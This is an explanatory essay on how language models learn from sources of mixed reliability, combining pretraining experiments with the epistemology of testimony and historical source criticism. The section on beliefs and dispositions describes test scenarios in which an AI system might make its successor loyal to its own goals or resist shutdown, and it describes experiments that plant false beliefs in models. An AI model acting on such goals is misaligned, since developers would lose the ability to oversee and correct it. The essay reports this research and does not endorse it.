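# Training language models to weigh their sources: what epistemology, historical method and pretraining experiments show

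## How a language model learns from text of mixed reliability

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write by predicting how existing text continues. The text comes mostly from the web, and its reliability varies enormously, since one collection can include journal articles, encyclopedia entries, advertisements, rumours and jokes. Readers usually know where a piece of text came from and can discount it accordingly, but the model is usually trained on the words without information about their source.

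Several research groups have tried to supply the missing information by labelling documents with their source or giving better sources more weight. They then check whether the finished model answers more accurately or behaves better. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, illustrate the problem with two web pages about Tim Cook of Apple, a meme ("Tim doesn't cook anymore") and a biography. Ordinary training treats the two as equivalent samples of text because of the loss function it minimises.

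### Next-token prediction

Developers first cut every document into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for each possible next token. Training compares this forecast with the token that actually follows and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that this token would have been a little more probable. The penalty for a poor forecast is the loss. Summed over every document $x$ in the corpus and every position $i$ in the document, it is

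$$L_{\text{plain}} = -\sum_{x}\sum_{i} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $x_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before position $i$. A token to which the model gave probability 1 costs nothing. At probability 0.5 the cost is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6.

The formula has no term for truth, authorship or publisher. Li, Cai and Shen (2026) point out in *KoCo* that a token counts the same whether it comes from a peer-reviewed theorem or casual forum chat. The model that scores best under this formula is the one whose probabilities match the corpus, including its errors.

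*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason for expecting real models to be roughly calibrated to their training corpus. Suppose the loss would fall if the probabilities of all strings above some threshold were scaled up or down together. Then training has not yet reached a minimum, and further training will make that adjustment if the model is flexible enough. Being calibrated to the corpus is different from being calibrated to the world, so the model can reproduce the corpus's errors, a problem the paper calls "garbage in, garbage out".

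Footnotes, slang and spelling all indicate where a document came from, and a model has to learn such cues to predict that a forum post will continue like a forum post. A model trained only to predict text may therefore represent a good deal about kinds of sources, but its training doesn't push it to favor one kind when they disagree.

### The stages of training

Language models are trained in stages, and an experimenter can intervene at any of them. Pretraining is the longest. The developers of Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, published all their data, so its pretraining is unusually easy to examine. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining text. Web pages make up 76.1% of the mix, academic PDFs 13.6%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04%.

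Midtraining comes next, and for Olmo 3 it used 100 billion selected tokens. The term had no standard definition until recently. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) proposes defining it as any phase between pretraining and post-training that is shorter than the former, longer than the latter, and mixes specialised material with general text. These early stages produce a base model, which continues text but does not yet act as an assistant. Post-training turns it into an assistant using example answers, pairs of better and worse replies, and often reinforcement learning, in which the model gets a reward for good outputs. Fine-tuning is the general term for training an existing model further on a smaller body of text, and many experiments on source reliability use it because it takes relatively little compute.

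Post-training can undo some of what a model learned from its corpus. Kalai and colleagues note that it reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. It can also make a model's probabilities a less accurate guide to how often its answers are right. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training and less so afterward. A finished assistant's answer to a disputed question therefore reflects both the corpus and post-training.

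The Olmo 3 developers removed exact and near copies from their web collection, which cut it from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. This removes the extra copies of a rumour pasted onto a thousand pages, but if eighty people repeat the rumour in their own words, their texts still count as eighty documents.

### Weighting, tagging and rewriting

Weighting changes how much each source contributes. If $s(x)$ is the source of document $x$ and $w$ the weight that the developer gives to that source, the loss becomes

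$$L_{\text{weighted}} = -\sum_{x} w_{s(x)} \sum_{i} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

A weight of zero removes a source, and a weight of three is roughly equivalent to showing each of its documents three times. Developers routinely weight sources, though seldom with reliability in mind. Ettinger and colleagues give an example of a sampling curve that repeats the top 5% of web text seven times and discards the bottom 40%. An automatic classifier ranks the text, and its examples of good text include answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. A fluent forum post can score well whether or not it is correct. The developers set the overall mix according to predicted performance on benchmark tasks. With that mix, they went through their collection of mathematical web pages about four and a half times but did not complete a single pass through Wikipedia.

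Tagging leaves the amounts alone and puts a description of the source in front of each document:

$$L_{\text{tagged}} = -\sum_{x}\sum_{i} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i},\, s(x))$$

Gao and colleagues tag documents with their web addresses. Li and colleagues use tags written by a small language model, such as "Source: Academic; Content: Reference; Stability: Evergreen". Both groups compute the loss only on the document's tokens, so the model learns to use the tag but isn't trained to predict it.

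Rewriting replaces the document with a new version $r(x)$ that includes its own context, then applies the plain loss to the new text. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite harmful web pages, producing over 100 billion tokens. In one example, the original is a bare caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, followed by website boilerplate. The new version is a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynching was and why it was wrong. The model being trained must predict this added context, whereas it does not have to predict a tag. Li and colleagues object that rewriting is expensive and risks losing the variety of the original text. In the Duluth example, the opening of the conversation also omits the place and year, which a historian would want to keep. Rewriting does not always add context. *Recycling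 the Web* (2025) has a model improve the structure and coherence of web pages to make them more informative as training text. That process could improve the wording of a false claim without improving its sourcing.

### One question and a hundred documents

Suppose a corpus holds 100 documents that answer the same question. Eighty are forum posts that give the wrong answer, A, and twenty are encyclopedia pages that give the right answer, B.

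Let $q$ be the probability that an untagged model gives to B. The average loss on the answer is $-0.8\log(1-q) - 0.2\log q$. Its minimum is 0.50 per document, at $q = 0.2$. A model that gave the correct answer, B, a probability of 0.9 would have an average loss of 1.86, so training pushes it back towards the error. A system that always outputs its most probable answer will say A every time, even though the model gives B a probability of 0.2.

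Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, ran a similar experiment, training small models from scratch on mathematics problems with contradictory solutions. When the false solutions all followed one consistent wrong rule and outnumbered the correct ones four to one, the model ranked the false answer higher in 90% of pairs. At three to two, the figure was 72%. Inconsistent errors did less damage. With four different random errors for every correct solution, a model of 86 million parameters gave the correct one 36% of the probability it spread over the possible answers, where copying the frequencies would have given 20%. The models were tiny and the subject was narrow, but the pattern makes sense. The arithmetic of the example fits a forum whose members all make the same mistake. If the eighty posters had made eighty different mistakes, B would be the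 most common answer even with its 20%.

If the encyclopedia has a weight of eight, its 20 pages count as 160 documents against the forum's 80, and the probability of B rises to 160/240, or two thirds. Any weight above four makes B the more probable answer, but a probability of 0.9 requires a weight of 36. Repetition alone won't reach that in practice, since Ettinger and colleagues cap it at seven because extra copies soon stop helping. To go beyond the cap, the developer has to remove forum posts. Weighting also favors the encyclopedia on every question, including those where the forum is more reliable.

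Tagging has a different effect. A model that has learned from tagged documents can give B a probability near 1 when the prompt begins with the encyclopedia's tag, and near 0 when it begins with the forum's. To see what happens with no tag, write the probability of a text as a sum over its possible sources:

$$p(x) = \sum_{s} p(s)\, p(x \mid s)$$

For answer B this comes to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0, which is 0.2 again. The tags separate the two sources without changing how often each one appears. Weighting changes the other factor, $p(s)$, and rewriting changes what each source contributes to $p(x \mid s)$.

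A model's default behaviour is what it does when the prompt has no source tag, and its conditioned behaviour is what it does after a particular tag. The example shows how much the two can differ. It also shows the main reason for caution about tagging, which is that tags alone do not determine default behaviour. Developers must also connect ordinary prompts to the better source, which they could do by weighting that source more heavily, inserting its tag into every prompt, or teaching the connection in post-training.

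The wording of a prompt can partly substitute for a source tag. If a question is phrased so that it comes from an encyclopedia with probability 0.9, the same sum gives B about 0.9 without a tag. But training with tags may make a model worse at inferring the source from the wording. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained models on sequences from artificial grammars, with tags that revealed which rules had produced each sequence. Tags lowered the prediction loss only when they were also present when the model was used. Given the first five tokens of a sequence and no tag, a model trained without tags completed it grammatically 81% of the time. A model trained with full tags never did, apparently because it had come to rely on them. Given fifty tokens, the two models performed about equally well.

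Gao and colleagues found a related problem in real text. A model trained only on tagged documents averaged 50.3 on ten benchmarks when they tested it without tags, while a model trained the ordinary way averaged 55.7. They fix this by dropping the tags for the last tenth of pretraining. The model can then be used normally, but in the example, four-fifths of those untagged documents would again be forum posts, and the loss on the untagged documents would again be lowest at 0.2.

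The analysis so far assumes a model that fits its corpus perfectly, but real networks don't. Training with tags might change what a network learns from later documents, and so shift its untagged answers away from the simple mixture. We can't determine whether this happens by algebra, so we need experiments.

### Beliefs, conditioned behaviour and dispositions

Experiments in this field measure different things, and a gain on one need not carry over to another.

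Here, a model "believes" a claim if it treats the claim as true across many uses, which implies nothing about inner experience. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted false claims in a 70-billion-parameter model, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F rather than the true 350 °F. They then asked for things that depend on the claim indirectly, such as code for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. They also challenged the model over several turns of debate and checked whether its internal activity resembled its response to true statements. When they supplied the false claim only in the prompt, the model used it in its work but often gave it up under challenge. Fine-tuning on documents that assumed the claim produced a belief that held up much better, a difference that a single answer would not have shown, though absurd claims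 were an exception.

Measuring conditioned behaviour requires asking the same questions with and without a tag in the prompt. Li and colleagues' model, which was trained with tags, was tested on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. It scored 36.6 without a tag in the prompt and 40.4 with a suitable one. A model with the same starting point and the same extra data but no tags scored 35.2. Most of the improvement appears only when someone supplies the tag, and the remaining 1.4 points are small enough to be noise.

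Dispositions are stable tendencies to act in a certain way, such as to deceive or to defer, so tests for them should make a model choose between actions. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help write 4,174 short scenarios, each with one aligned option, in keeping with human oversight and intentions, and one misaligned option. In one scenario, an AI system designing its successor must decide whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The researchers averaged each model's choices over eight prompt formats (four wordings, each with the answers in both orders) and also used personality questionnaires. They define a base model's "alignment prior" as the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviour it produces when a prompt casts it in a particular role.

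That role complicates the idea of a default, because a prompt that opens by telling the model it is an AI assistant influences which voices in the corpus the model imitates, even without a source tag. The answers also record what the model predicts an AI assistant would choose, which is weaker evidence than its actions with real tools. And a model's disposition can differ from its beliefs. It might correctly report that fictional AI systems tend to resist being switched off, yet choose to comply when the scenario puts it in their place.

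## How philosophers and historians judge testimony

A developer who wants to label or weight sources first has to decide which ones deserve trust and why, a problem philosophers and historians have long studied. Philosophers use "testimony" to mean anything one person tells another as true, so it covers a textbook or a stranger's directions as well as evidence in court.

### Hume and Reid

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that people have reason to trust testimony only because experience has taught them to (*Of Miracles*, section X of his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, 1748; Hume, 1910 edition). In his view, a report does not by itself guarantee that the event took place. People believe witnesses because they have found that reports usually match the facts, and that most human beings remember tolerably well, lean towards the truth and are ashamed to be caught lying. If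 experience had shown otherwise, Hume says, nobody would have the least confidence in testimony.

On this view, trust comes in degrees. Hume lists circumstances that should lower it: the witnesses contradict each other, they are few or of doubtful character, they have an interest in what they affirm, or they speak with hesitation or too much vehemence. When a report is improbable, Hume weighs experience of how often such witnesses are right against experience of how often such events happen, and subtracts the weaker from the stronger. Testimony is enough to establish a miracle, which goes against all experience of nature, only if its falsehood would be even more miraculous. Hume accepts that this rule can lead someone to reject a true report. He says that an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts of frost "reasoned justly".

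The philosopher Thomas Reid thought that trust comes first and experience corrects it. In *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764) he argued that nature has given people two matching tendencies, one to tell the truth and one to believe what they hear. His best evidence was that small children believe nearly everything and learn to doubt later. If trust grew out of experience, it would be weakest at first and increase as they gathered evidence.

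This explains how people come to believe things, but Hume wanted to know whether they have good reason to. Reid's followers answer his question by comparing testimony with the senses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, they argue that whatever reason we have for treating perception as a basic source of justification, we have a similar reason for treating testimony as one. Nobody proves that eyesight is reliable without relying on it, for example. The comparison is limited because speakers, unlike the senses, can have a motive to deceive.

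### The modern dispute

Philosophers now call Hume's position reductionism, because it reduces trust in testimony to trust in perception, memory and inference, and they call Reid's position non-reductionism. The best-known modern attack on Hume is C. A. J. Coady's *Testimony* (1992), which argues that Hume's justification is circular. To confirm what Alice says I may need to ask Bill, and to confirm that Bill is honest I may need to ask Carly, and eventually I run out of people or come back to Alice. Nor could anyone check enough reports in person. Most people have verified almost nothing of what they believe about medicine or ancient history, and they would have no right to those beliefs if they first had to check for themselves that testimony is generally reliable.

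According to *Against Coady on Hume on Testimony*, Coady also argued, drawing on Wittgenstein and Donald Davidson, that communication would be impossible unless many beliefs were true. On this view, a child could never learn what "cat" means from speakers who used the word at random.

Hume's defenders have several answers. *David Hume's Reductionist Epistemology of Testimony* interprets Hume as basing trust in testimony on knowledge of human nature, which requires much less checking than a tally of verified reports. The most developed answer comes from the Oxford philosopher Elizabeth Fricker in *Against Gullibility* (1994). She agrees with Coady that nobody can show that testimony in general is reliable without relying on testimony, but she denies that anyone needs to. Under her position, called local reductionism, a hearer only has to judge whether a particular speaker is trustworthy about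 a particular statement, and ordinary evidence is often enough for that.

Fricker counts a speaker as trustworthy when her statement is sincere and she is competent, meaning that if she sincerely made that statement on that occasion, it would be true. A speaker can be sincere without being competent, or competent without being sincere, and both vary with the topic. A notoriously inaccurate person can still tell you what they had for breakfast, and a generally reliable person may be unreliable about a quarrel in which they are emotionally involved. Hearers may assume sincerity so long as they stay alert for signs of deceit, but they may assume competence only on everyday matters that people nearly always get right. On anything harder, they need to know something about the speaker's abilities and circumstances. Coady's point about communication doesn't help here, because even if most assertions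 are true, a hearer still has to decide whether to believe a particular one.

She also requires the evidence for a speaker's trustworthiness to be separate from the evidence for what the speaker said. If I judge an informant trustworthy only because I already knew that her claim was true, her word gives me no further support for it.

Fricker's account is weakest on monitoring. She thinks a speaker's manner very often betrays a lie. Michaelian's *In defence of gullibility* (2010) argues from psychological research on deception that watching speakers for signs of untrustworthiness is about as reliable as trusting them blindly. This is a serious objection to what she says about judging sincerity, but less so to what she says about judging competence, and readers of documents have no tone of voice to judge anyway. Other critics point to three-year-olds, who learn from their parents without being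 able to assess them, and to travellers who take directions from a stranger in a foreign city. Fricker later exempted young children. The traveller is harder to explain, though a stranger seldom has anything to gain by misdirecting people and usually knows the neighbourhood.

The American philosopher Jennifer Lackey gives the best-known counterexample to Reid's side. Sam, walking in a forest, sees an alien drop a book. It looks like a diary in English, and on the first page he reads that tigers have eaten some of the alien's companions. Sam has no evidence against the report, so a non-reductionist seems to have to say that he may believe it. Lackey thinks believing it would be plainly irrational. The aliens might customarily deceive one another, their language might only look like English, or the book might be science fiction.

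Perrine, in *In Defense of Non-Reductionism in the Epistemology of Testimony*, replies that Sam does have a reason for doubt. He knows that he has never dealt with a source of this kind and, from long experience, how testimony can go wrong. If Sam had found the book on the path and taken it for a human traveller's, Perrine would let him believe it. The reply saves non-reductionism as a theory, but in practice it comes close to Fricker's view, since an adult who must hesitate over every unfamiliar kind of source is already assessing sources.

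Lackey takes a middle position, which she calls dualism. On this view, the speaker must be reliable, and the hearer needs some positive reason to think so, but only enough that trusting the speaker isn't irrational. She also separates the reliability of a statement from the speaker's beliefs. In another of her examples, a creationist teacher, Stella, tells her class what the textbook says about human evolution. Stella doesn't believe it, but the children can still learn it from her.

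### Choosing between experts

Most of this dispute concerns a single speaker whom nobody contradicts. The American philosopher Alvin Goldman points out in *Experts* (2001) that a general right to believe people doesn't help when two of them disagree, because the hearer can't believe both. He asks how a novice with no worthwhile opinion of their own on a question can choose between two experts. He finds five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, assessments by people in a position to judge expertise, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

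Experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice. Many of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice can't tell whether they are true, and the novice is also badly placed to judge how well they support the conclusion. The novice can still watch the experts debate, and if one rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, that is some sign that the first knows more. But a well-coached witness can fake this, and Goldman warns against reading much into quick and smooth replies.

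Credentials are the most familiar assessment of expertise. Goldman observes that they are a form of agreement, since examiners certify students who have mastered the methods and accepted the facts that the examiners consider fundamental. If a whole profession is mistaken, it certifies students who have learned its mistakes. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes's critique of mental health professionals, which cast serious doubt on their expertise despite their qualifications.

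On the influence of interests, he cites a 1999 study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, by Mark Friedberg and colleagues, that compared published reports on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Part of the gap could arise if companies mostly pay for studies of drugs that already look promising. A bias shared by a whole field is harder for an outsider to detect. If researchers who compete for money all overstate their evidence, asking a second researcher won't help.

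Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence of expertise. He argues that novices can check an expert's past answers without sharing the expertise, because a question that is beyond them at one time can be easy at another. In 2000 an ordinary person couldn't say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing in the street there on that day will know. Similarly, a car owner can check a mechanic's advice by seeing whether the recommended repair gets the car running again. Many such questions have an enormous number of possible answers, so repeated success is unlikely to be luck. Once a few experts have proved themselves this way, a novice can extend some trust to the people those experts train or recommend.

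The method requires access to the record and questions that someone eventually settles. A juror usually has neither. Goldman calls his conclusion mixed, and *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that philosophers should abandon the problem.

### Source criticism

Historians have the further difficulty that they can't question most of their witnesses. German and French scholars set out their working rules in manuals in the late nineteenth century, notably Ernst Bernheim's *Lehrbuch der historischen Methode* (1889) and Charles-Victor Langlois and Charles Seignobos's *Introduction to the Study of History* (1898). Martha Howell and Walter Prevenier's *From Reliable Sources* (2001) is a modern manual in the same tradition.

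Historians first check whether a document is what it appears to be, who produced it and when, and whether copyists have altered it. The classic case is the Donation of Constantine, a decree in which the fourth-century emperor supposedly gave the pope authority over the western empire. In 1440 the Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla showed that its Latin belonged to a later age. It also mentioned "satraps", a Persian title out of place in an imperial Roman decree. Although such a forgery is worthless as evidence about Constantine, historians can still use it to learn about the people who wanted the decree to exist.

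Once historians know what a document is and what its author meant, they ask whether to believe it. Langlois and Seignobos divide this question into good faith and accuracy, the same division Fricker made almost a century later between sincerity and competence. Under good faith, they ask whether the author stood to gain, belonged to a party, wanted to please the public or was embellishing a story. Under accuracy, they ask whether the author was in a position to observe the event, and whether one person could have observed it at all. A soldier can report what happened in his trench, but his figure for the enemy's total losses must come from another source. Historians therefore judge a document statement by statement. They give extra weight to an admission that damages its author.

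Langlois and Seignobos also tell historians to begin from distrust, the opposite of Reid's advice. Much of the difference comes from circumstances. A traveller who needs directions has to decide on the spot and will soon find out if they were wrong. A historian has more time to decide, and surviving documents are often those that somebody had a motive to write and keep.

Closeness to the event matters because a story can pick up errors each time someone retells it. Hume opens his essay with a version of this argument, borrowed from Archbishop Tillotson, that the evidence for an event must weaken as it passes from the eyewitnesses to their disciples. But a later account can be more accurate than an eyewitness's. A careful historian who compares twenty accounts of a battle fifty years later may understand it better than anyone who fought in it, though the historian can't add new observations.

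A statement's genre affects how much it is worth as evidence. Medieval authors wrote saints' lives to edify, so a miracle in one of them may follow a convention of the form, while a monastery's account book can be reliable about the price of grain. Perrine makes a similar point about the diary in Lackey's example, since diaries contain plenty that nobody should take as a factual report. Lackey's example would have been clearer if the book were a ship's log.

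Finally, historians check whether sources depend on each other. If three chronicles describe a siege and two of them copied the third, they count as one witness. Shared mistakes are the best clue to copying, because two people who saw the same siege will agree on much that is true but are unlikely to misspell the same name and give the same wrong year for an event.

The psychologist Sam Wineburg tested whether historians read this way. For "Historical Problem Solving" (1991), he asked eight historians and eight able high-school seniors to think aloud while studying eight written accounts and three paintings of the fighting at Lexington in 1775, which opened the American Revolutionary War. The accounts included eyewitness statements, a passage from a school textbook and an extract from a historical novel. The historians looked at a document's source before reading the text 98% of the time,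 compared with 31% for the students. They also compared the accounts with one another far more often. The students tended to rank the textbook among the most trustworthy documents, while the historians ranked it near the bottom.

Several of the historians did not specialise in American history, which suggests that the difference came from habit as much as knowledge. Sixteen people is a small sample, however. The study is good evidence about how historians read, but because nobody knows for certain who fired first at Lexington, it can't show that reading this way leads to true conclusions more often.

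### How much a second witness adds

Probability theory gives a way to calculate what a report is worth. Let $H$ be a claim and $E$ the fact that a source has reported it. Bayes' rule in odds form is

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not }H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not }H)}$$

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a witness would report an event with probability 0.8 if it had happened and 0.2 if it hadn't. The likelihood ratio is 4. If the event had a probability of 0.2 beforehand, the odds were 1 to 4, and the report raises them to 1 to 1, a probability of 0.5. A second, independent witness of the same quality multiplies the odds by 4 again, making them 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8.

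Now suppose that the second witness simply repeats the first. Goldman works out what happens. Write $X$ for the first person's report and $Y$ for the second's. The likelihood ratio for the two together is

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not }H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not }H)}$$

Someone who copies everything will repeat the report whether it is true or false, so both probabilities in the second fraction are 1, the fraction cancels, and the answer stays at 0.5. Goldman's example is a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes. They are exactly as reliable as he is, but once you have heard the guru, they tell you nothing new.

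A second report can add nothing even if the copying is incomplete. If the second person follows the first 40% of the time, and would do so equally often whether the claim was true or false, the fraction is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. For a second report to add anything, the second person must be more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. A partly independent witness does add some support. If the second witness copies half the time and otherwise observes for himself as well as the first did, the second fraction is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

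Mistaking copies for independent reports quickly produces large errors. A listener who treated five copies of one report as five witnesses would raise the probability of a claim from 0.2 to 0.996, when the right answer is 0.5. Two independent witnesses should also outweigh any number of copies of one opposing report, but next-token training does not discount copies.

Independence also bears on Hume's argument about miracles. Take an event with a probability of one in a million. One witness with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises this to about four in a million, so Hume is right to remain unconvinced. Ten such witnesses, if independent, multiply the odds by more than a million and raise the probability to about 51%. Enough mediocre witnesses can therefore establish something very improbable if they haven't influenced one another. Hume doubted that any miracle had enough good witnesses, and religious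 enthusiasm can lead many people to make the same mistake.

Goldman describes two ways a novice can judge one expert to be independent of another. The expert may have reached the view separately, for example through a different experiment. Or the expert may have heard the other's reasons, looked for flaws and found none, which is still some evidence because a critical listener might have caught an error. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, we may presume independence and count how many experts hold each view. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in one field so often take their views from the same teachers and authorities. Goldman seems to be right, so a novice who knows nothing about how opinions spread in a field should treat the number of people who share one as weak evidence.

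### Learning about a claim and its source together

The calculation so far assumes that the listener knows how reliable the witness is. Usually the listener has to estimate that too, and the report itself is part of the evidence. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann treat the two questions together in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). In their basic model a source is either fully reliable, and reports the truth, or unreliable, and gives an answer that has nothing to do with the facts. Let $r$ be the probability that the source is reliable and $a$ the probability that an unreliable source would assert the claim anyway. The likelihood ratio of a report is then

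$$\frac{r + (1-r)a}{(1-r)a}$$

With $r = 0.6$ and $a = 0.5$ this comes to 4, the value in the example above, so a claim with a prior probability of 0.2 again rises to 0.5. But because the claim was improbable, the listener should also lower the probability that the source is reliable, from 0.6 to 0.375. People react in roughly this way when a sensible friend says that she has seen a ghost.

If a second, independent source makes the same claim, the claim's probability rises to 0.8 and the first source's reliability goes back up to 0.6. Historians value agreement between unconnected documents highly partly because it is evidence about the documents' reliability as well as about the event.

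The same arithmetic makes a reader's trust in a source depend partly on what the reader already believed. Suppose two readers both begin by giving a newspaper a 0.6 chance of being reliable. It then publishes a political claim that the first reader thinks has a 0.8 chance of being true and the second a 0.2 chance. The first reader raises their estimate of the paper's reliability to about 0.71, while the second lowers theirs to 0.375. When the paper next reports on an unrelated matter on which both are undecided, the first reader gives the report a 0.85 chance of being true and the second 0.69. Neither reader has miscalculated, but if their original opinions about the political claim had no good basis, neither do their changes in trust.

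Scientists often judge colleagues by how far they agree with them. The philosopher Philip Kitcher calls this direct calibration, and it works well for people who know their subject but is risky for everyone else. It is an error to use an opinion to rate a source and then cite that source as fresh support for the same opinion. Fricker's condition rules this out because it keeps evidence about the speaker separate from evidence for the claim. The practical safeguard is to test sources on questions that somebody has settled by other means, as in Goldman's eclipse example.

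Six criteria recur in this literature. They apply once a reader has established that a document is genuine and knows what kind it is. The first four affect the likelihood ratio of a single report. Independence affects whether a reader may multiply the ratios of several reports, and fit with other evidence affects how probable the claim was before the report.

| Criterion | Question to ask |
|---|---|
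| Track record | How often have the source's earlier claims proved right when others could check them? |
| Competence on the topic | Does the source have the knowledge and ability to get this particular kind of question right? |
| Interest | Would the source gain anything if people believed the claim, whether or not it is true? |
| Closeness to the event | Did the source observe the event directly, and if not, how many retellings lie in between? |
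| Independence | If another source were wrong about this, would this one be likely to make the same mistake? |
| Fit with other evidence | How probable is the claim, given everything known apart from this report? |

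## Experiments with artificial sources whose accuracy is known

In a real training corpus, nobody knows how often each website is right, and sites that differ in accuracy also differ in subject, style and length. If a model learns more from one site than from another, any of these differences could be the reason. Several researchers have therefore built their own corpora, where they decide what is true and how often each source gets it right. These experiments can show that an effect can arise from ordinary next-token training, and they let researchers add or remove its possible causes. They can't show how large the effect would be in trillions of tokens of web text, where most sources are right about some subjects and wrong about others, and it is seldom clear from the text which source was right.

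### Implicit meta-learning

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model learns more from new claims by a source it has seen turn out right than from new claims by one it has seen turn out wrong. They count a claim as internalised to the extent that the model treats it as true when answering related questions. For example, a model that had internalised "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would tell someone who wanted to visit the tower to go to Rome.

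The researchers started with Pythia, an openly published 2.8-billion-parameter model already trained on ordinary text, and six facts about each of 4,000 famous people: gender, dates of birth and death, region, occupation and nationality. They replaced every name with an alias, a random string such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. A short document called a definition links the alias to a name. Each definition opens with a tag, another random string that stands for its source. Because the tag is random, the model can't have learned its meaning in pretraining.

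Fine-tuning had two stages. In the first, the model read definitions of aliases and, in separate documents, questions about those aliases with their answers. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, while definitions with the other tag never did. In the second stage, the model read definitions of new aliases, with the same two tags but no questions or answers. The table shows four aliases at each step of the experiment, with made-up tags.

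| | Reliable tag ("hvtkpo") | Unreliable tag ("zmwbxd") |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 definition | hvtkpo xyz Cleopatra | zmwbxd abc Socrates |
| Stage 1 answers | xyz was a queen and lived in Egypt | abc was a king, lived in the UK and died in the 19th century |
| Stage 2 definition | hvtkpo bgn Darwin | zmwbxd qwe Curie |
| Stage 2 answers | none | none |
| Answer to "What did the person do?" if the model internalised the stage 2 definition | scientist | scientist |

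After the first stage, the model answered new questions about an alias better if it had read a correct definition than if it had read none, and slightly worse if it had read a false one. The benefit of correct definitions was expected, since they help the model predict the answers in its training data. In the second stage, treating the tags differently did not help the model predict its training data. Yet when answering questions afterwards, it treated bgn as Darwin more often than it treated qwe as Curie. The gap was small but statistically significant over 20 runs, each with new aliases, tags and groupings of people. It was wider when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, although the model got fewer of those questions right overall.

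During training, the model predicted the text of both kinds of definition equally well, but afterwards it used one kind more than the other. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because the model learned how to learn although nobody designed the training to teach it that.

The test questions carried no tag, so this is a change in the model's default behaviour. The algebra for the encyclopedia and the forum couldn't determine whether such a change would occur. But each new alias had only one definition, so the experiment doesn't show what the model would believe if one source identified bgn as Darwin and the other as Curie. That kind of conflict was the difficulty in the encyclopedia example.

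The researchers also gave some of the new definitions a third tag, which the model had never seen. The model was better at naming the entity behind an alias when the alias had this unfamiliar tag than when it had the reliable one. The researchers are unsure why, and the reliable tag did better when they trained on the documents of both stages together. The two-stage result therefore shows that a bad record reduces a source's influence on the model, but not that a good record raises it above that of an unfamiliar source. On this one measure, the model looks more like Reid's children, who start by believing and learn to doubt, than like Hume's reasoner.

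### When the tag outweighs the evidence

A tag that is always right or always wrong is unrealistic, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied how often the tags matched the facts. When each tag was right half the time, the model's use of a definition depended on whether it agreed with the answers, and the tag had no effect. As the tags became more informative, the model's use of a definition depended more on its tag.

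At 95%, a definition's tag mattered more than whether the definition agreed with the answers in the training data. Suppose a definition with the reliable tag identifies xyz as Cleopatra, but every answer about xyz in the training data describes a nineteenth-century scientist. Another definition, with the unreliable tag, identifies abc as Socrates, and the answers about abc fit Socrates. The model internalised false definitions like the one for xyz more than true definitions like the one for abc. *Meta- (out-of-context) learning in neural networks* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023), the paper's first version, already reported this finding, which it measured by asking who each alias was.

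A careful reader would have decided the other way. A source that is right 95% of the time gives odds of 19 to 1 in favour of what it asserts, but several answers inconsistent with Cleopatra should easily overturn that. This is why historians judge each statement in a document separately. If the result carries over to real corpora, labelling a generally excellent newspaper as reliable will also make its occasional mistakes harder to correct.

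A further problem is that the model in this experiment learns to treat a tag as reliable when the definitions that carry it help predict other documents, whether or not those definitions are true. Because the researchers wrote those documents, the useful definitions are also the true ones. On the web, a site that promotes a popular conspiracy theory also helps predict the thousands of pages that repeat it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that common misunderstandings could poison a model in this way.

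### Conditions for the effect

Larger models showed more implicit meta-learning, which first became noticeable in the Pythia models at 1 billion parameters. This is probably because a model has to know that Socrates did not live in the UK before it can identify the unreliable source. Kitcher makes a similar point about scientists, who can judge colleagues by agreement only if they know the subject themselves.

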